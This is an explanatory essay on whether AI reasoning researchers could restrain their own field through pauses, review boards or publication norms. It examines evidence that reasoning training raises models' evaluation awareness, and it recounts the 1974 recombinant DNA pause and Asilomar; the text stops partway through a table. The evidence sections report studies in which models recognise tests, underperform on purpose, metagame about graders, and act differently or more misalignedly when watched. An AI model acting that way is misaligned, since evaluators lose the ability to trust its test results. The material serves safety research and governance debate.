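# Can AI reasoning researchers govern their own field? Pauses, review boards and publication norms for work that may make models more self-aware

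## What the question is and why reasoning researchers face it

Self-governance in science means that a research community makes and applies rules for its own work without being legally required to. Biologists, physicists and cryptographers have each tried it when they feared that their results could do serious harm. In March 2026, four AI researchers argued to a workshop on logical reasoning in language models that the workshop's own topics contribute to a dangerous trait in those models, situational awareness (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026, *Position: The Reasoning Trap*). They also argued that the workshop's members are responsible for anticipating this. Situational awareness is roughly a model's ability to work out what it is, how its developers trained it and whether someone is testing it.

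The workshop met on 26 April 2026 in Rio de Janeiro at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large annual machine learning conference. The organisers' announcement, *Logical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, gives ordinary reasons for the work. Medical diagnosis, legal reasoning and checking scientific hypotheses all need sound inference, and models still make mistakes on problems with many premises and give answers that contradict each other.

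Sahoo and his co-authors asked the workshop for a "dual mandate", under which the people who improve reasoning would also study what the improvement makes possible. They deny that present models are dangerously aware, that better reasoning must end in catastrophe, and that the research should stop. Their argument that reasoning and awareness are linked may or may not be right. The question here is what the workshop's members could have done if they had fully accepted it.

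### What reasoning researchers work on

A language model is a program that predicts the next word in a text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers.

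Developers produce reasoning models mainly by reinforcement learning, in which they score a model's attempts and make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started with a base model that could only continue text and gave it problems, such as maths problems, whose answers a simple program could check. It rewarded the model for correct final answers and for setting out its reasoning separately from the answer. DeepSeek supplied no worked solutions at this stage. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reports that the model's responses grew longer and its final answers improved as training went on. A later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) adds that the model began to check its steps and backtrack without being told to.

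That first version's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples at the start, a reward for keeping to one language, a round of training on selected outputs, and a final round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. The early stage matters most here because the reward covered the answer and its layout, but not how the model reached the answer. The model learned to check its own work without being directly rewarded for it, so it is reasonable to ask what else a model might learn this way.

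Work of this kind belongs to capabilities research, whose aim is to make models able to do more, as opposed to making them safer. Reasoning research is the part of it that improves multi-step inference, and the workshop sorted that inference into the three classical modes of logic:

- Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. The library closes on Mondays and today is Monday, so the library is closed.
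- Induction generalises from cases. The bus has come late on every wet morning this month, so it will probably come late on the next one.
- Abduction picks the best explanation for something observed. There is a puddle under the refrigerator, so the refrigerator is probably leaking, though somebody may have spilled a glass of water.

Sahoo and colleagues argue that a model can apply all three to facts about itself as readily as to libraries and buses.

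### What situational awareness is, and is not

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes situational awareness as the skill of identifying which of the facts a model has learned apply to itself and its present context, and using them when choosing what to do. A model can have this skill to varying degrees. The relevant facts include what behaviour its supervisors are looking for, what data they probably trained it on, and what interface it acts through.

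Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, give a stricter definition. A situationally aware model knows in technical detail how developers build and test models like it, can recognise which stage of that process it is in, and understands that this knowledge applies to itself. To explain the last condition, they imagine that Brad Pitt wakes with total amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He knows the fact, but he will not look for the medicine until he realises that he may be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model could have learned the contents of many papers on safety testing and still not use them in a safety test.

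*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a simple test in which the prompt asks for a reply in German if the reader is an AI and in English if it is not. A model that replies in German has connected a general instruction with a fact about itself, but it has shown little more than that, because developers routinely train their assistants to say they are AI systems.

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, together with its ability to act on that knowledge. People often call it self-awareness, a word that suggests an inner life the definition leaves out. Ngo and colleagues warn against this confusion and point out that behavioural tests can measure the skill. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the philosopher Ned Block's notion of access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning and for controlling action,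 from sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pleasure and suffering. Situational awareness has something in common with access consciousness but implies nothing about sentience, just as a phone's settings page can list the phone's model and software version without implying that the phone feels anything.

### Why a model that recognises a test is a problem

Safety researchers care most about one part of situational awareness, evaluation awareness, which is the ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Developers rely on tests when they decide whether to release a model, and a test is informative only if the model behaves similarly outside it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways a model's behaviour can change when it recognises a test. The model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it has worked out that a simulated action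 hurts nobody. It may also hide an ability by underperforming on purpose, or cheat by using what it knows about how such tests work.

AI models can distinguish tests from real use. Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked twelve models to identify which were which. They measured the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one; guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. The ability also shows when no one asks about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, reading only a model's internal activity, could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied.

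Li and colleagues did not measure whether models act on what they recognise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. That is somewhat reassuring, but the same paper mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment, meaning how far its conduct matches its developers' intentions, because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The two reports are compatible. A test can lose its value even when a model does nothing wrong, because the evaluator can no longer tell what produced the model's good behaviour.

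This makes reasoning research an unusual case of dual-use research, meaning research whose results can be used for both good and serious harm. In the standard example, a biologist publishes a method and someone malicious misuses it, so the remedy is to keep the method from such people. If Sahoo and colleagues are right, the feared harm in reasoning research comes with the improved model itself, even when it is used only by the well-meaning people who improved it.

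### Who makes up the field, and who can bind whom

University groups do much of the published work. Thirteen of the workshop's fourteen organisers listed a university affiliation, and the fourteenth works at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. University groups depend on publishing because students need papers to graduate and their supervisors need them to win the next grant.

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, publish selectively. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that industry produced more than 90% of 2025's notable models and that developers of the most capable ones increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. According to Fudan University's summary of the report, developers released 80 of 95 notable models without training code and made only four fully open source.

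DeepSeek belongs to another group, the makers of open-weight models, who let the public download a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and retrain it, and the maker cannot recall the copies.

These groups overlap. The workshop's reviewers included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Microsoft, and its organisers offered companies a keynote slot for $10,000. *The Reasoning Trap* has four authors, two of whom hold posts at Amazon Web Services and Meta. If academics adopted a norm, these people could therefore bring it into the companies, though they would not have the authority to impose it there.

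Each body in the field has authority over only part of it. An employer can stop a project by its own staff or forbid them to publish it. A funder can attach conditions to a grant, but these bind a university group far more tightly than a company funded by sales and investment. Conferences routinely make rules a condition of entry. For example, ICLR expects workshop organisers not to take part in assessing submissions from their own institutions, and expects any workshop that admits AI systems as primary authors or reviewers to declare this in its proposal. None of these bodies can give orders to a rival lab. Governments can, but the field is no longer governing itself if the law imposes the rules.

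Conferences have the clearest power to make rules for the whole field, but their rules apply only to papers that authors choose to submit. The companies with the most capable models depend least on submitting papers.

### Three instruments

Research communities that have tried to restrain themselves have mostly reached for a pause, a review board or a publication norm.

A pause, or moratorium, is an agreed stop to a defined kind of work, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. It is the only one of these instruments that halts work across a whole field, including secret work, provided that everyone who does the work has joined. It gives people time but does not undo existing results. It also needs a boundary that people can recognise, which is hard to draw in reasoning research. The workshop's topics ranged from connecting models to external logic solvers to stopping them from contradicting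 themselves, and a team that only wants a more reliable medical assistant may be doing either.

A review board examines proposed or finished work for risk and can ask for changes or refuse it. Unlike a pause, it can stop one project while letting others proceed. But a board can review only what people submit, and its refusal binds only those who have accepted its authority or whose employer, funder or publisher enforces it. It must also be able to judge the risk, and the tools for measuring situational awareness are still new. Li and colleagues found that the choice of questions and transcripts given to a model could shift scores enough to change how models ranked.

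A publication norm is a shared expectation about what researchers may publish, when, and with what accompanying information. It can slow the spread of a method, or make researchers report a side effect they would not otherwise have looked for. Sahoo and colleagues want the second kind of norm, under which every reported gain in reasoning would come with a measurement of situational awareness. No publication norm stops a lab from using a method it never meant to publish. Secrecy also has a drawback, because the labs' growing opacity already makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results and check safety claims, according to Fudan's summary.

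### Why restraint is hard

Each of these instruments faces the same difficulty, because a group that holds back bears the whole loss itself while everyone benefits. Suppose there are *n* groups, and that when one holds back, it loses *c* and every group, itself included, gains *b*. Holding back then changes a group's own position by *b* − *c*, and if all the groups hold back, each ends up with *nb* − *c*. When *c* is between *b* and *nb*, every group is better off if all hold back than if none do, but each would do better still by being the only one that doesn't.

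Suppose there are ten groups, and each one that holds back loses 5 but gives every group, itself included, a benefit of 1. If all ten hold back, each has a net gain of 5. If one defects, meaning it does what the field's norm forbids, it gains 9 and the other nine gain 4 each. A group that holds back alone has a net loss of 4.

The arithmetic understates the incentive for restraint, because part of the benefit is private. A lab that can trust its own tests learns what it is about to sell, and a researcher may value a reputation for care. But the arithmetic also overstates the effect of partial restraint by assuming that nine restrained groups deliver nine tenths of the benefit. When one defector publishes a training recipe or releases a model's weights, everyone else has the method too, and the restraint of the other nine may have achieved only a delay.

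Researchers can avoid even the mildest rule by taking their papers elsewhere. If the Rio workshop had refused papers without a safety measurement, an author could have gone to NeurIPS's *Foundations of Reasoning in Language Models* in December 2025, AAAI's *Logical and Symbolic Reasoning in Language Models* in Singapore in January 2026, or IJCAI's *Logical and Symbolic Reasoning of Large Language Models* in Bremen in August 2026. The organisers would have lost the paper, but the method would still have reached the same readers.

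## Does better reasoning make models more self-aware?

Any rule for reasoning research would take up researchers' time and reduce the number of papers they publish, so those who propose one need to show that the research really does raise models' situational awareness. Sahoo and colleagues offer a formal proof that it does, but the proof fails. Experiments published in 2026 support a weaker claim, that long reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers seems to make models remark more often that they are being tested. It is less clear that such training makes them better at telling a test from ordinary use. In the small models compared so far, simply turning on written reasoning made no reliable difference to that skill.

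### The argument in *The Reasoning Trap*

Sahoo and colleagues divide situational awareness into five levels:

1. Self-recognition: the model can identify itself as an AI.
2. Context recognition: it can distinguish one setting from another, such as a test from ordinary use.
3. Training awareness: it understands how its developers trained it and what they rewarded.
4. Strategic awareness: it reasons about how its answers may affect its own future, for instance whether its developers will modify it.
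5. Self-modelling: it can predict its own behaviour and knows the limits of its own reasoning.

They think frontier models have firmly reached the first level and are beginning to reach the second. They place the danger at the fourth and fifth levels.

Each mode of inference gives a model a way to learn about itself. A model can use deduction to draw conclusions from facts it already has about itself. It can use induction to find patterns, such as that people who probe borderline cases methodically tend to be testers. Using abduction, a model with no internet access, no memory of earlier conversations and no knowledge past a certain date might conclude that it is a language model trained on a fixed body of text. According to the paper, induction takes a model from the first level to the second, abduction to the third and deduction to the fourth, and the fifth needs all three at once.

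The proof starts from the premise that rules of inference are the same for any subject. If P is true, and Q is true whenever P is, then Q is true, whether P concerns the weather or the model itself. Sahoo and colleagues infer that any general improvement in a model's reasoning about the outside world also improves its reasoning about itself. They consider training on step-by-step solutions, rewards for well-formed arguments, and connections to external logic solvers. In each case, they say, the same network handles sentences about metals and about language models.

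Models also hold some true premises about themselves, such as who made them and when their knowledge ends. A better reasoner can derive more from these premises. The paper's theorem is that improving a model's reasoning therefore never lowers its self-awareness, and raises it if the improvement is large enough. As a corollary, no general method can improve a model's reasoning about the world while provably preventing any increase in its capacity to reason about itself.

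If the corollary were true, researchers could not lower the risk by choosing safer methods, so self-governance would mean either stopping the work or continuing it and measuring the side effect.

### Where the proof fails

The claim about rules is correct, but a language model is a trained network, and its skill at applying a rule can vary with the subject. An accountant may keep a client's books perfectly and misjudge her own spending, though the same arithmetic applies to both. Because the same weights process sentences about the model and sentences about other subjects, training on one kind could affect the other, but the effect need not be large or an improvement. Sahoo and colleagues promise a definite gain only where an improvement works through "general inference mechanisms", which is nearly circular. Researchers would need to test whether a particular training method works that way.

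Abilities that concern the self do not all improve together. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 15 abilities they group under awareness. Models with higher overall scores tended to be worse at keeping track of which facts their own solutions had used and at giving consistent answers about themselves. Models that did about equally well on a hard science-reasoning test could also differ widely in overall awareness scores. Because the models came from different makers, these comparisons do not isolate the effect of reasoning training, but they do not fit the idea that one general skill improves all of these abilities.

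The paper's main example of deduction is actually abduction, which infers a likely explanation from an observation. In it, a model reasons that systems trained on people's ratings give answers that people like, that it gives such answers itself, and that people's ratings therefore probably shaped its own training. Sahoo and colleagues label this *modus ponens*, the rule that leads from P, and "if P, then Q", to Q, but the model reasons from Q back to P. Similarly, if the library closes on Mondays and it is closed today, then today may be Monday, but it may also be a public holiday. Abduction can be sensible, but its strength depends on how many other explanations fit. A better reasoner might notice those other explanations and trust the conclusion less.

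This is a problem for the theorem, whose proof assumes that better reasoning never removes a conclusion the model could already reach. That assumption holds for deduction from fixed premises, but getting better at induction and abduction partly means giving up poor generalisations and explanations.

Even where the assumption holds, the theorem shows little, because its proof counts new conclusions that a model can derive about itself as increased awareness. That makes "better reasoning brings more awareness" true almost by definition. The usual definitions require more. On Berglund and colleagues' account, the model must also understand that the facts apply to itself. And a model may never actually draw a conclusion that it could derive.

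Induction also has a practical limit. A model with no memory between conversations, like the one Sahoo and colleagues assume in their example of abduction, cannot compare thousands of conversations while it is in use. It would have to learn the regularities during training.

The proof does not fully support the corollary. Sahoo and colleagues examine the methods that researchers use now and conclude that no method could do better. They add that removing text about AI from the training data would not help, since a model can pick up facts about itself in conversation. They also argue that a mechanism that blocks self-directed reasoning would have to recognise such reasoning, which is already a form of self-awareness. But the developer could run a separate program alongside the model to recognise it.

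The corollary also refers to preventing "any" increase, so only a method that prevented the increase completely would contradict it. A method that removed 99% of the increase would not. Sahoo and colleagues themselves think partial measures could provide a useful safety margin, and compare them to making a lock harder to pick.

They also give a formula for how improvements combine. If *d*, *i* and *a* are the gains in deduction, induction and abduction, awareness rises in proportion to

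(1 + *d*)(1 + *i*)(1 + *a*) − 1.

A gain of 0.9 in deduction alone gives 1.9 × 1 × 1 − 1 = 0.9. Spreading the same gain evenly, 0.3 to each of the three modes, gives 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 − 1 = 1.197, a third more. The authors conclude that a workshop on all three modes, such as the one in Rio, creates disproportionately more risk than a workshop on one.

The extra 0.297 comes entirely from the decision to multiply. Sahoo and colleagues did not fit the formula to any data, and nobody has a scale on which 0.3 of deduction equals 0.3 of induction. If the modes can instead substitute for one another, so that a model strong in one gains less from the others, a natural formula would be 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *i*)(1 − *a*). It gives 0.9 for the concentrated gain and 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657 for the even one, which reverses the order. Simple addition gives 0.9 for both. The formula from Sahoo and colleagues illustrates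 the idea that the modes reinforce each other but provides no evidence for it.

Without the proof, the link between reasoning and awareness is a hypothesis about what training does. It is a reasonable one, given that DeepSeek's model learned to check its own work unprompted.

### What changes during training

The most direct way to test the hypothesis is to examine one model at several points in its training. OpenAI did this with its reasoning model o3 in *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, published in March 2026. The study covers a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training, and uses test scenarios from earlier work with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Over that stretch, the share of alignment tests that o3 identified as such in its chain of thought rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the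 training included no alignment tests. o3 never identified a capability test as an alignment test, so it had not begun to call everything an alignment test.

OpenAI also measured metagaming, a wider category that covers any reasoning about how someone outside the scenario's story might grade, reward or supervise the model's actions. Metagaming rose on both kinds of test. In a scenario that tests whether a model will falsify records, it rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. OpenAI shows these curves only for that scenario and only for metagaming. Because longer reasoning leaves more room for such remarks, length may still explain part of the increase elsewhere, including the rise from 2% to 20.6%.

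The remarks also depended on the incentives in the scenario. In one test, remarks about evaluation increased over training when the instructions said that a high score would block the model's release, but did not increase significantly when the instructions said that a low score would.

This is good evidence that capabilities training can raise stated awareness, but it does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The training may have improved many skills at once, and OpenAI had no otherwise identical model without that training for comparison. OpenAI studied o3 in depth and says more recent training runs show the same trend.

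In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) compared two versions of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Both versions had the same base model, earlier training and reinforcement learning data, but the newer one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The newer version mentioned evaluation roughly twice as often, very probably because of the extra training, since the versions differ in nothing else. Bharadwaj and Kirk warn that the result may not carry over to frontier models, which developers train quite differently.

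However, the rates of evaluation awareness in OLMo are low. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* tested it at its main training stages with 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty, collecting three answers to each and using a second model to judge them. In the version with 32 billion weights, the share of answers with any sign of evaluation awareness rose from 3.8% before the reasoning stage to 6.1% after it. In the version with 7 billion weights, it rose from 2.5% to 3.2%. The judge rated nearly all of these signs as weak or ambiguous. In the larger model, 0.13% of answers contained an explicit remark or something stronger, both before and after the reasoning stage.

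The same study tracked the internal signal that separates test prompts from ordinary ones. The signal was already present in the base model, grew stronger when the developers trained the model on example answers, and stayed about level through the reasoning stage. Reasoning training may therefore have changed what OLMo writes more than it changed this internal signal. Across all six models in the study, the signal on a given prompt hardly predicted whether the model would remark on a test, with a correlation of at most 0.19 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match).

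Companies also report awareness in their own models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests. According to the card, stated awareness increased over training and ended at about the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though Anthropic had changed its training procedure. This makes it less likely that the awareness was an accident of one procedure. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* says that reports on later models, including OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, also record evaluation awareness. Finding awareness in a finished model does not show how much of it came from reasoning training.

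### Comparing models with and without reasoning

Researchers can also compare models that write out their reasoning with similar models that do not. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the "thinking" and "instruct" versions of three models. The instruct versions answer without an extended chain of thought. The researchers used 240 prompts, half in the dense, technical style of AI researchers and half in the plainer style of ordinary users. They told every model that it was helping a real user, then asked whether the interaction looked real or like an evaluation. The table shows how often each model answered "evaluation".

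| Model | Version | All prompts | Researcher style | Ordinary style | Difference between styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B | Instruct | 11.7% | 18.3% | 5.0% | 13.3 points |
| Qwen3-80B | Thinking | 42.5% | 57.5% | 27.5% | 30.0 points |
| Qwen3-235B | Instruct | 39.6% | 59.2% | 20.0% | 39.2 points |
| Qwen3-235B | Thinking | 48.9% | 63.6% | 34.5% | 29.1 points |
| Kimi-K2 | Instruct | 50.0% | 78.3% | 21.7% | 56.6 points |
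| Kimi-K2 | Thinking | 78.2% | 95.8% | 60.5% | 35.3 points |

The thinking versions answered "evaluation" more often than the instruct versions in all three pairs, by 9.3 to 30.8 percentage points, and none of these gaps is likely to be due to chance. But in two of the pairs, the thinking version separated the two styles less sharply. Those two models had become more likely to answer "evaluation" to any prompt. That answer was not exactly wrong, since every prompt was part of an experiment. The comparison therefore measures how readily a model classifies a prompt as a test, but not how accurately it detects one.

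Training that has nothing to do with logic can have a similar effect. Baek and colleagues also trained four models to be more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to give people the answers they seem to want. All four became more sensitive to signs that they were being evaluated, and the increase was statistically significant in three.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately 37 open models could distinguish tests from real use in 500 chat transcripts. It scored each model by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the measure described earlier, on which guessing scores 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, so given one test transcript and one real one, it would rate the test as more test-like about 71 times in 100. Needham and colleagues had earlier measured 0.819 for human readers.

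AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it does not change if a model begins to rate every transcript as more test-like but keeps them in the same order. A model can therefore answer "evaluation" much more often without getting better at detecting evaluations.

Nayan and colleagues ran several Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off, and AUROC changed by less than 0.015 in every pair, which is within the range of chance. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised AUROC much more, by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. Models ten times larger scored about 0.07 higher.

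Much of the models' apparent skill came from responding to the prompts' layout. Nayan and colleagues also used prompts in which some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked casual. The best score fell to 0.622 on these prompts. Google's 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, barely better than guessing.

They then compared six measures of evaluation awareness across the models, including skill at sorting transcripts, strength of the internal signal and sensitivity to rewording. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures was significantly correlated. This is a further problem for *The Reasoning Trap*, whose theorem treats awareness as one quantity that goes up or stays level, because a training method could raise one measure without changing the other five.

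### How the results fit together

These findings can all be true, even though they seem to conflict, because the studies measured different things. The studies of o3 and OLMo counted models' unprompted remarks, Baek and colleagues counted answers to a direct question, and Nayan and colleagues measured accuracy. Similarly, a shop assistant who has just heard about mystery shoppers may mention them more often and suspect more customers without getting better at identifying them.

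The studies also varied reasoning in different ways. OpenAI compared stages of a training run, and Bharadwaj and Kirk compared a shorter run with a longer one. The thinking and instruct models in the table are separate releases with different training. Nayan and colleagues switched Qwen3's thinking mode on and off. A Qwen3 model with that mode off has still been through reasoning training and may retain whatever it learned there about tests. Nayan and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence about the training that Sahoo and colleagues worry about most. It is more relevant to methods that don't change the weights, such as asking a model to work step by step, and is mildly reassuring about those.

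Size may also matter. Nayan's models had at most 32 billion weights, while those in the table have 80 billion or more. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to explain why they judged a prompt to be a test. In models with fewer than 5 billion weights, more than 90% of the reasons concerned the prompt's layout or obviously invented details. Near 12 billion weights, that share fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved recalling a known benchmark or working out what the prompt was for. If a small model identifies tests by their layout, better reasoning has little to add. However, the stated reasons may not be the real ones, and the smallest of the three models in the table has the largest gap.

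Attempts to find a general law relating model size to self-awareness have produced conflicting results. They rely on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues released in 2024 to test what models know about themselves and their circumstances. In some of its tasks, a model must recognise its own writing or choose a plan that an AI could carry out. The studies of model size use a part of the dataset with 400 prompts, half from evaluation and half from ordinary use. One prompt is a request for a lecture on the critical path method, a technique for planning projects.

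In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) measured the internal signal in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion weights. They reported that the signal follows a power law, meaning that each doubling in model size multiplies it by the same factor. They left out the Qwen models, which did not fit, citing earlier work that found benchmark questions in Qwen's training data.

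Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, added Qwen back to the sample and tested more sizes within each family. In Qwen 2.5, the signal rose to an AUROC of 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and partly recovered at larger sizes. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorised the test questions. On this evidence, a model's size is not enough to predict its awareness, and size is the weakest of the three explanations for the disagreement.

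### Whether awareness changes behaviour

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. The summary of *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports experiments in which covert harmful behaviour increased when evaluation awareness was removed and decreased when it was added. Baek and colleagues describe a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed almost no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests but misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. Bharadwaj and Kirk cite work by the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute which found that stated awareness of being tested makes newer open models look safer than they are.

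The earlier finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested covers only what they write, and a model may detect a test without mentioning it. Nayan and colleagues directly altered the internal signal for being tested in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The model complied with harmful requests more often when they pushed the signal towards "evaluation" and less often when they pushed it towards ordinary use. The shift was 7.5 percentage points, in the direction that would make the model look less safe in a test.

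They also tested 35 models on 200 harmful requests, with and without short framings. On average the models complied with 18.0% of the requests without a framing, 12.2% when told that the situation was real, and 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer. Both framings had nearly the same effect, so the models may have been responding to any hint that the answer mattered.

In OpenAI's study, misaligned actions increased or stayed common in many scenarios even as the model reasoned about oversight more often. The effects of later training varied by scenario. In the scenario about falsified records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of cases and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight or only stopped writing it down. In the scenario where a high score would block release, metagaming rose from 23.5%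 to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

Recognising a test can make a model behave better, worse or no differently, depending on the model and the test. This makes safety scores hard to trust, because evaluators rarely know in advance which effect to expect. It does not show that a model that recognises tests will use that knowledge to deceive anyone. Such reasoning is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding agent and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

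### Self-knowledge that users need

Some situational awareness is useful. A doctor who asks about a newly approved drug needs a model that knows when its training data ends. Sahoo and colleagues list that date among the facts a model could use to make dangerous inferences, along with its lack of internet access and its lack of memory between conversations, but users are better off when a model knows all three. One of the questions they propose for measuring awareness invites the model to meet a friend for coffee. A model that explains that it cannot come gives the right answer and also shows self-recognition.

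Knowing one's limits is a large part of self-awareness. Li, Xu and colleagues showed models hard questions and asked whether they thought they could solve them. In a separate test, they compared the models' stated confidence with how often the models were right. Most models did poorly at judging their limits. The researchers also tested engineers, doctoral students and high-school students. Even the lowest-scoring human group beat the median model by 18.1% on metacognition, which includes judging one's own confidence, and by 50.6% on self-awareness, which includes knowing what one does not know. A medical assistant that improved on these measures would be safer to use.

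*The Reasoning Trap* places a model's knowledge of its own limitations at level five, alongside the abilities it considers most dangerous. If reasoning researchers reported awareness as a single number, that number could rise by the same amount whether a model had learned to admit ignorance or to spot safety tests.

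## How biologists paused recombinant DNA research

Reasoning researchers who wanted to restrain their field would have to act before anyone knew how large the danger was. Molecular biologists did this in July 1974, when eleven of them asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that nobody had shown to be harmful. The pause lasted about seven months, until biologists agreed on safety conditions under which most of the work could resume. Historians know of no one who broke the pause. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, then imposed such conditions on everyone it funded.

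Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983), describes the usual method. Researchers take a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium carries in addition to its chromosome. They cut it open with an enzyme and mix it with similarly cut DNA from another organism, such as a frog. Some of the rings close around a piece of frog DNA. The researchers put these rings back into bacteria, which copy the frog DNA along with their own whenever they divide. This yields large amounts of a single gene to study, and the bacteria may also use the gene to make a useful protein, such as insulin.

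### From a student's project to a public letter

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer class that she planned to put genes from the tumour virus SV40 into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The course instructor raised the first objection because he feared that a strain carrying cancer-causing genes might escape and spread. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Berg at first saw no real danger, but Mertz gave up the experiment.

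Two years later, the technique had become much easier. In June 1973 a majority of attendees at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. Its chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote that researchers might create new kinds of viruses with unpredictable effects, and suggested that the Academy set up a study committee. The Academy asked Berg to lead it. By then, according to Time's *Doomsday*, other scientists were requesting plasmids for the kind of tumour-virus experiment his laboratory had dropped.

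The committee published its answer as a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). It asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

- Type 1: making new self-copying plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to form toxins, that those strains did not already have. This type also covered plasmids that combined resistance to several clinically useful antibiotics, unless the combination already existed in nature.
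- Type 2: joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

The committee urged scientists to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses, but it did not ask them to stop. It asked the NIH to form an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early the next year. The signatories acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that worthwhile experiments might be delayed or lost.

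The letter defined the experiments by the materials they used, so biologists could tell whether the request applied to them. Research on AI reasoning has no such obvious boundary. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had pioneered the technique and so had much to lose by waiting.

In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the US government's bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan found no known violation of the voluntary pause. In an article on making human insulin, Johnson recalls that work in his organisation stopped until after the international meeting. Nobody inspected laboratories, so a secret breach could have gone unnoticed. The request was also modest, since it covered only some experiments and everyone expected to revisit it within months.

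### The Asilomar conference

The international meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, counts 155 participants: 83 from American research, government and industrial institutions, 51 from similar institutions abroad, and 21 from the press. The organisers invited people who were doing or considering the research, experts who could help assess its hazards, and others chosen by the session chairs. They did not seek official representatives of government agencies. Most of the scientists were molecular biologists. A few lawyers spoke about legal liability, and ethics was on the programme. Reporters had to wait until the meeting ended to publish their stories.

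The organisers drafted a statement on the third night. On the last day, participants debated it section by section and voted by a show of hands. They disagreed about how dangerous particular experiments were, but an overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could resume with suitable precautions.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched each level of estimated risk to a level of containment, meaning precautions that keep organisms from escaping. The participants therefore no longer had to choose between allowing all experiments of a given type and stopping them all.

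| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
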